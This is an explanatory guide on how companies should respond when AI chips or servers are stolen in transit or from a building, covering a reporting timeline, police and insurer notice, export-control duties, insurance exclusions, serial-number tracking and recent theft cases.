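The times below are suggested targets for a stolen load or a large loss from a building. For a truck, timing starts when the driver misses a check-in and doesn't answer the phone, or at the latest when the load is six hours overdue. For a building, it starts when a recount confirms that a complete server or at least eight chips are missing.

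| Within | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Confirm the loss | Shipping desk, or two people in the storeroom |
| 45 minutes | Call the police and the carrier | Security manager |
| 1 hour | Freeze records and video | Security manager |
| 2 hours | Produce the exact serial list | Asset manager |
| 4 hours | Tell the insurer and a cargo-theft database | Insurance manager |
| 8 hours | Tell the maker and the server builder | Asset manager |
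| 24 hours | Decide whether to tell export authorities | Export lawyer or compliance officer |

Confirming the loss means ruling out simple mistakes, such as a truck waiting at the wrong gate. If the escort has crashed or the tracking signals contradict each other, the security manager should skip this step and call the police.

The police first need the number plates, the driver's details and the truck's last known position. The list of chip serial numbers can follow. It is best to call the police force where the truck was last seen and, if different, the one where it was loaded. The caller should get a report number, because the insurer and the chipmaker will probably ask for it. If the carrier's staff may be involved, the caller should tell the police before contacting the carrier.

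The security manager writes to the warehouse, carrier, broker, landlord and tracking company, asking them to keep video, door logs, emails, tracker data and the history of inventory edits. Petrol stations and truck yards may record over their video within a week or two, so the police should request it early. Nobody should wipe a hijacked computer before an investigator has copied it.

Suppose Northfield AI loses a truck carrying 40 eight-chip servers, worth about $9.9 million. Its list of missing hardware needs at least 400 entries, one for each of the 40 chassis, 40 baseboards and 320 GPU modules. The asset manager should add the UUIDs and certificate fingerprints if the server builder recorded them, and send everyone the same numbered version of the list. Omitting a serial makes a stolen chip easy to sell, and including an extra one could cause the maker to refuse service on a chip that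 Northfield still has. The asset manager should also ask the police to confirm that they have entered the serials in the national stolen-property database.

### Why reports come late

A truck averaging 55 miles an hour can be up to 55 miles away after one hour and 330 miles away after six. The search area grows with the square of that distance, so it becomes 36 times larger. Rogelberg reports that the trailer from the $15 million Reno theft of July 2025 was found about 280 miles away. That is roughly a five-hour drive, so the thieves could have emptied the trailer on the first night, two weeks before authorities found it.

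Thefts by deception are especially slow to detect because the paperwork looks normal and the driver appears to have done the job. Detection can take weeks, according to *The Fight Against Cargo Theft*, a study by Short and Murray (2025) for the American Transportation Research Institute. CargoNet data in the study show that such thefts rose from 2.2 percent of total thefts in 2018 to 25 percent in 2023.

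Unclear custody causes more delay. The seller may think the buyer became responsible for the goods at the dock, while the buyer thinks the seller is responsible until delivery. The broker waits for the carrier, which waits for a subcontractor. The contract should name one company that must report a loss, and allow any of the others to report it if that company has not done so within an hour.

A receiver who doesn't know when a delivery is due won't notice that it's missing. Even if the receiver does notice, the only list of serial numbers may be with the supplier, whose office could be closed for the weekend. Sending the receiver the delivery date and serial list in advance prevents both problems. It might have shortened the 15 days between the shipment's departure and the report of its loss in the Oakland case.

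Police forces can lose time too. Stolen goods often cross several jurisdictions before they are sold, and Short and Murray point out that the need for police forces to coordinate gives thieves more time. When part of a load disappears, the receiver may discover the loss hundreds of miles from the crime. The owner should give every force the same contact person and the other forces' report numbers.

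### Which reports are compulsory

A private company in the United States generally has no legal duty to report the theft of its property. Most of its reporting duties come from contracts.

| Whom to tell | Legal duty in the US | Contractual duty |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Generally none | Theft insurance often requires it |
| Carrier | None | A written claim by the deadline in the contract, usually at least nine months for interstate loads |
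| Insurer | None | Prompt notice, sometimes within a fixed number of days |
| Cargo-theft database | None | Rare |
| Maker and server builder | None | Possible under a support or resale agreement |
| Lessor or lender | None | Usual if the chips are leased or pledged |
| Export authorities | No general duty to report a theft, but a licence or approval may impose one | Possible under the sales contract |

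A used server, unlike a new one, may have customer data on its drives, so its theft can create a separate duty to notify a regulator. European law gives a company 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data.

Exporting or re-exporting a controlled chip without the required licence is an export violation, as a Justice Department court filing explains, but theft alone is not. The thief or a later buyer would therefore commit the violation, not the owner. The owner must still check the conditions of any export licence that covered the shipment. A Data Center Validated End User should also ask BIS whether it has to report the loss before its next six-monthly report.

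Even when the law doesn't require a report, telling BIS within a day makes sense if the chips are export-controlled and there is any sign that they are going abroad. BIS may be able to alert customs officers while the chips are still in the country. The company should consult a lawyer first if its own employee or customer may have diverted the chips, because the report could amount to an admission, though voluntary disclosure usually reduces the penalty for a violation. The company's report should call the chips "missing" unless there is evidence of theft, since an insider may have invented the theft to cover a diversion.

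The duty may soon broaden. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required licensed exporters to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user. Exporters should check whether the negotiated text keeps that clause.

### What insurers require and exclude

A trucker's cargo insurance pays for goods the trucker is responsible for, up to a limit, often $100,000. That would cover less than 1 percent of the Oakland load's value. The owner of AI chips therefore needs its own insurance for goods in transit and storage.

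Policies differ, but several common exclusions matter for chips:

| Common exclusion | Loss it may leave uncovered | What to arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Goods handed over because of a trick | Fictitious pickup | Explicit cover for theft by deception |
| A shortage shown only by a stock count | Modules missing from a storeroom | Agreement on what evidence of theft is enough |
| Goods in an unattended vehicle | Trailer taken overnight | Approved parking and locks |
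| Dishonest employees | Theft by an insider | A crime policy that includes contractors |
| Delay and loss of use | Weeks without the computing power | Separate cover for lost business, if available |

Because of the exclusion for stock shortages, an owner who can say only that the count is 16 chips short may get nothing. Badge logs, video and a confirmed sighting of each chip the week before make theft much easier to prove.

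Insurers may also require two drivers, hidden trackers or no stops in the first 200 miles, and may refuse to pay if the shipper promised an escort and didn't send one. After a loss, they typically want prompt notice, a police report, and proof of ownership and value. The owner should not sign anything that releases the carrier from liability, because the insurer may want to recover the payout from the carrier.

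An insurance policy that pays the original invoice price of a server bought in 2025 may not cover a replacement at late-2026 prices. Once the insurer has paid in full, it usually has a claim to any chips the police recover. The owner should record that claim in the inventory so that nobody puts the chips back into service or sells them by mistake.

Some companies don't report thefts because they fear higher premiums, according to FreightWaves' *Fear of high premiums keeps cargo theft underreported*. In the survey behind Short and Murray's study, 82.2 percent of carriers reported every theft to the police and almost 9 percent never reported any, according to CCJ's *Cargo theft costs trucking $18 million per day, most loads never recovered*. The carriers lost an average of $29,108 per theft, which is about the cost of a single module. An owner can hardly claim insurance on an $11.4 million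 load without reporting the theft, but if the deductible is $250,000, the owner of a single stolen module has no payout to gain by reporting it. The police and the maker still need its serial number.

### What the maker can do with a serial number

Besides refusing support, the maker can mark the serial number as stolen and watch for the chip in repair and support requests. If someone asks for help with it, the maker can keep the correspondence and pass the details to the police. If someone sends the chip in for repair, the police may be able to seize it. The server builder usually handles warranty claims, so it also needs the list of stolen serial numbers. Most chips now in use can't be disabled remotely.

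These measures work only if buyers check where their chips came from. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves target AI data center supplies in $1.3 million heists* points out that companies buying servers will probably want receipts and warranties, which thieves cannot supply, and can check serial numbers with the manufacturer. But some buyers may give up receipts and warranties for a lower price. In 2021, thieves stole a truckload of EVGA gaming graphics cards, and EVGA announced that it would not register them or honour their warranties. A few months later, a major retailer in Vietnam was selling some of the cards at a discount.

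A maker should ask for a police report number and proof of ownership before it marks a chip as stolen. Otherwise, a seller in a payment dispute could get an honest customer's support cut off by reporting the chip stolen. The owner should ask for written confirmation of the mark, and have the maker remove it if the owner recovers the chip.

### How much comes back

Nobody seems to have published a recovery rate for stolen technology or AI chips. The nearest figures cover all kinds of freight. Chris Spear, the head of the American Trucking Associations, cited the institute's survey in written testimony to the House Judiciary Committee. The survey found that 73.5 percent of the cargo stolen from motor carriers is never recovered, and only 2 percent of thefts end in full recovery. The carriers surveyed had 555 thefts in 2023, which implies about 11 full recoveries.

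The recovery rate for AI chips could be higher or lower. Serial numbers make electronics easier to trace than food, which is the most commonly stolen cargo. But thieves who have a foreign buyer waiting may send chips abroad before the police have a list of the serial numbers.

Trackers and tips played a large part in the recoveries of 2026. On 18 June, the Cook County sheriff's office in Illinois received a tip about a trailer holding $300,000 of copper wire from Alabama, according to Kundu, in *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware*. The trailer's tracker was still transmitting from a truck yard near Chicago, although someone had replaced the number plate with one stolen in Wisconsin. The yard's owner then told investigators that the same suspects had left another trailer there a week earlier, which contained about $1 million of data-centre equipment stolen in Florida.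 Without the owner's information, the second trailer might have stayed there until the thieves came back for it, so it is worth sending a description of a stolen trailer to truck yards along the route.

California authorities announced in May that they had seized $4 million of allegedly stolen cargo, including data-centre cooling equipment, and arrested one person, TechSpot reports. In June, the state's Highway Patrol recovered more than $2.2 million of goods from three alleged thefts, including the switches made for Meta. Together with the Illinois trailers, these recoveries come to about $7.5 million, or 2.5 percent of CargoNet's estimated losses for that quarter. The true share is probably higher, since police don't announce every recovery. The published accounts mention copper, cooling equipment and switches, but no AI chips.

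Police may keep recovered hardware as evidence for months while it loses value. The owner can ask them to photograph it, record the serial numbers and release it early. Staff should then test every module before using it, because thieves may have swapped parts.

Courts can also order thieves to repay their victims. In a multi-state cargo-theft case, a court sentenced one defendant to 13.5 years in prison and ordered the defendant to pay $1,165,193, according to the US attorney's office in southern Indiana. Collecting that much from someone in prison will probably be slow.

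### The Southern California burglary crew

By November 2025, federal prosecutors had charged six people whom authorities link to thefts of as much as $22 million over five years. In the largest known theft, in December 2024, burglars took Nvidia chips worth $7.04 million from a warehouse in Burlingame, California. The chips were bound for Supermicro. Police had been trying to stop the group since at least 2020, according to The Mercury News' *As Bay Area tech companies rake in billions*. Its members allegedly broke into warehouses and distribution centres and emptied trailers while the drivers waited at red lights.

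The charges are much narrower than the allegations. All six are charged with conspiring to commit two thefts, neither of them the Burlingame burglary. One was an attempt to rob a trailer parked outside a car dealership in Fremont in August 2025, and the other was the theft of $100,000 of Apple watches in Ohio that October. SFist's *Alleged SoCal Tech Burglar Crew Charged With Stealing $22 Million* (2025) also links the group to the theft of nearly $200,000 of Nvidia chips in Fremont in June.

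Investigators had identified some of the suspects years before these charges. Raids in 2022 turned up firearms, radio jammers and about $618,000 in suspected stolen merchandise, The Mercury News reports. They also turned up a pneumatic jack that prosecutors connect with earlier burglaries, according to SFist. The group allegedly used fraudulently registered cars, switched number plates and watched for police surveillance, which would have made it hard to link individual suspects to specific thefts. Seized goods can help establish those links if the owner's list of serial numbers shows which theft they came from. SFist does not report any recovery of the Burlingame chips. The case was still pending in November 2025, and all six defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted.
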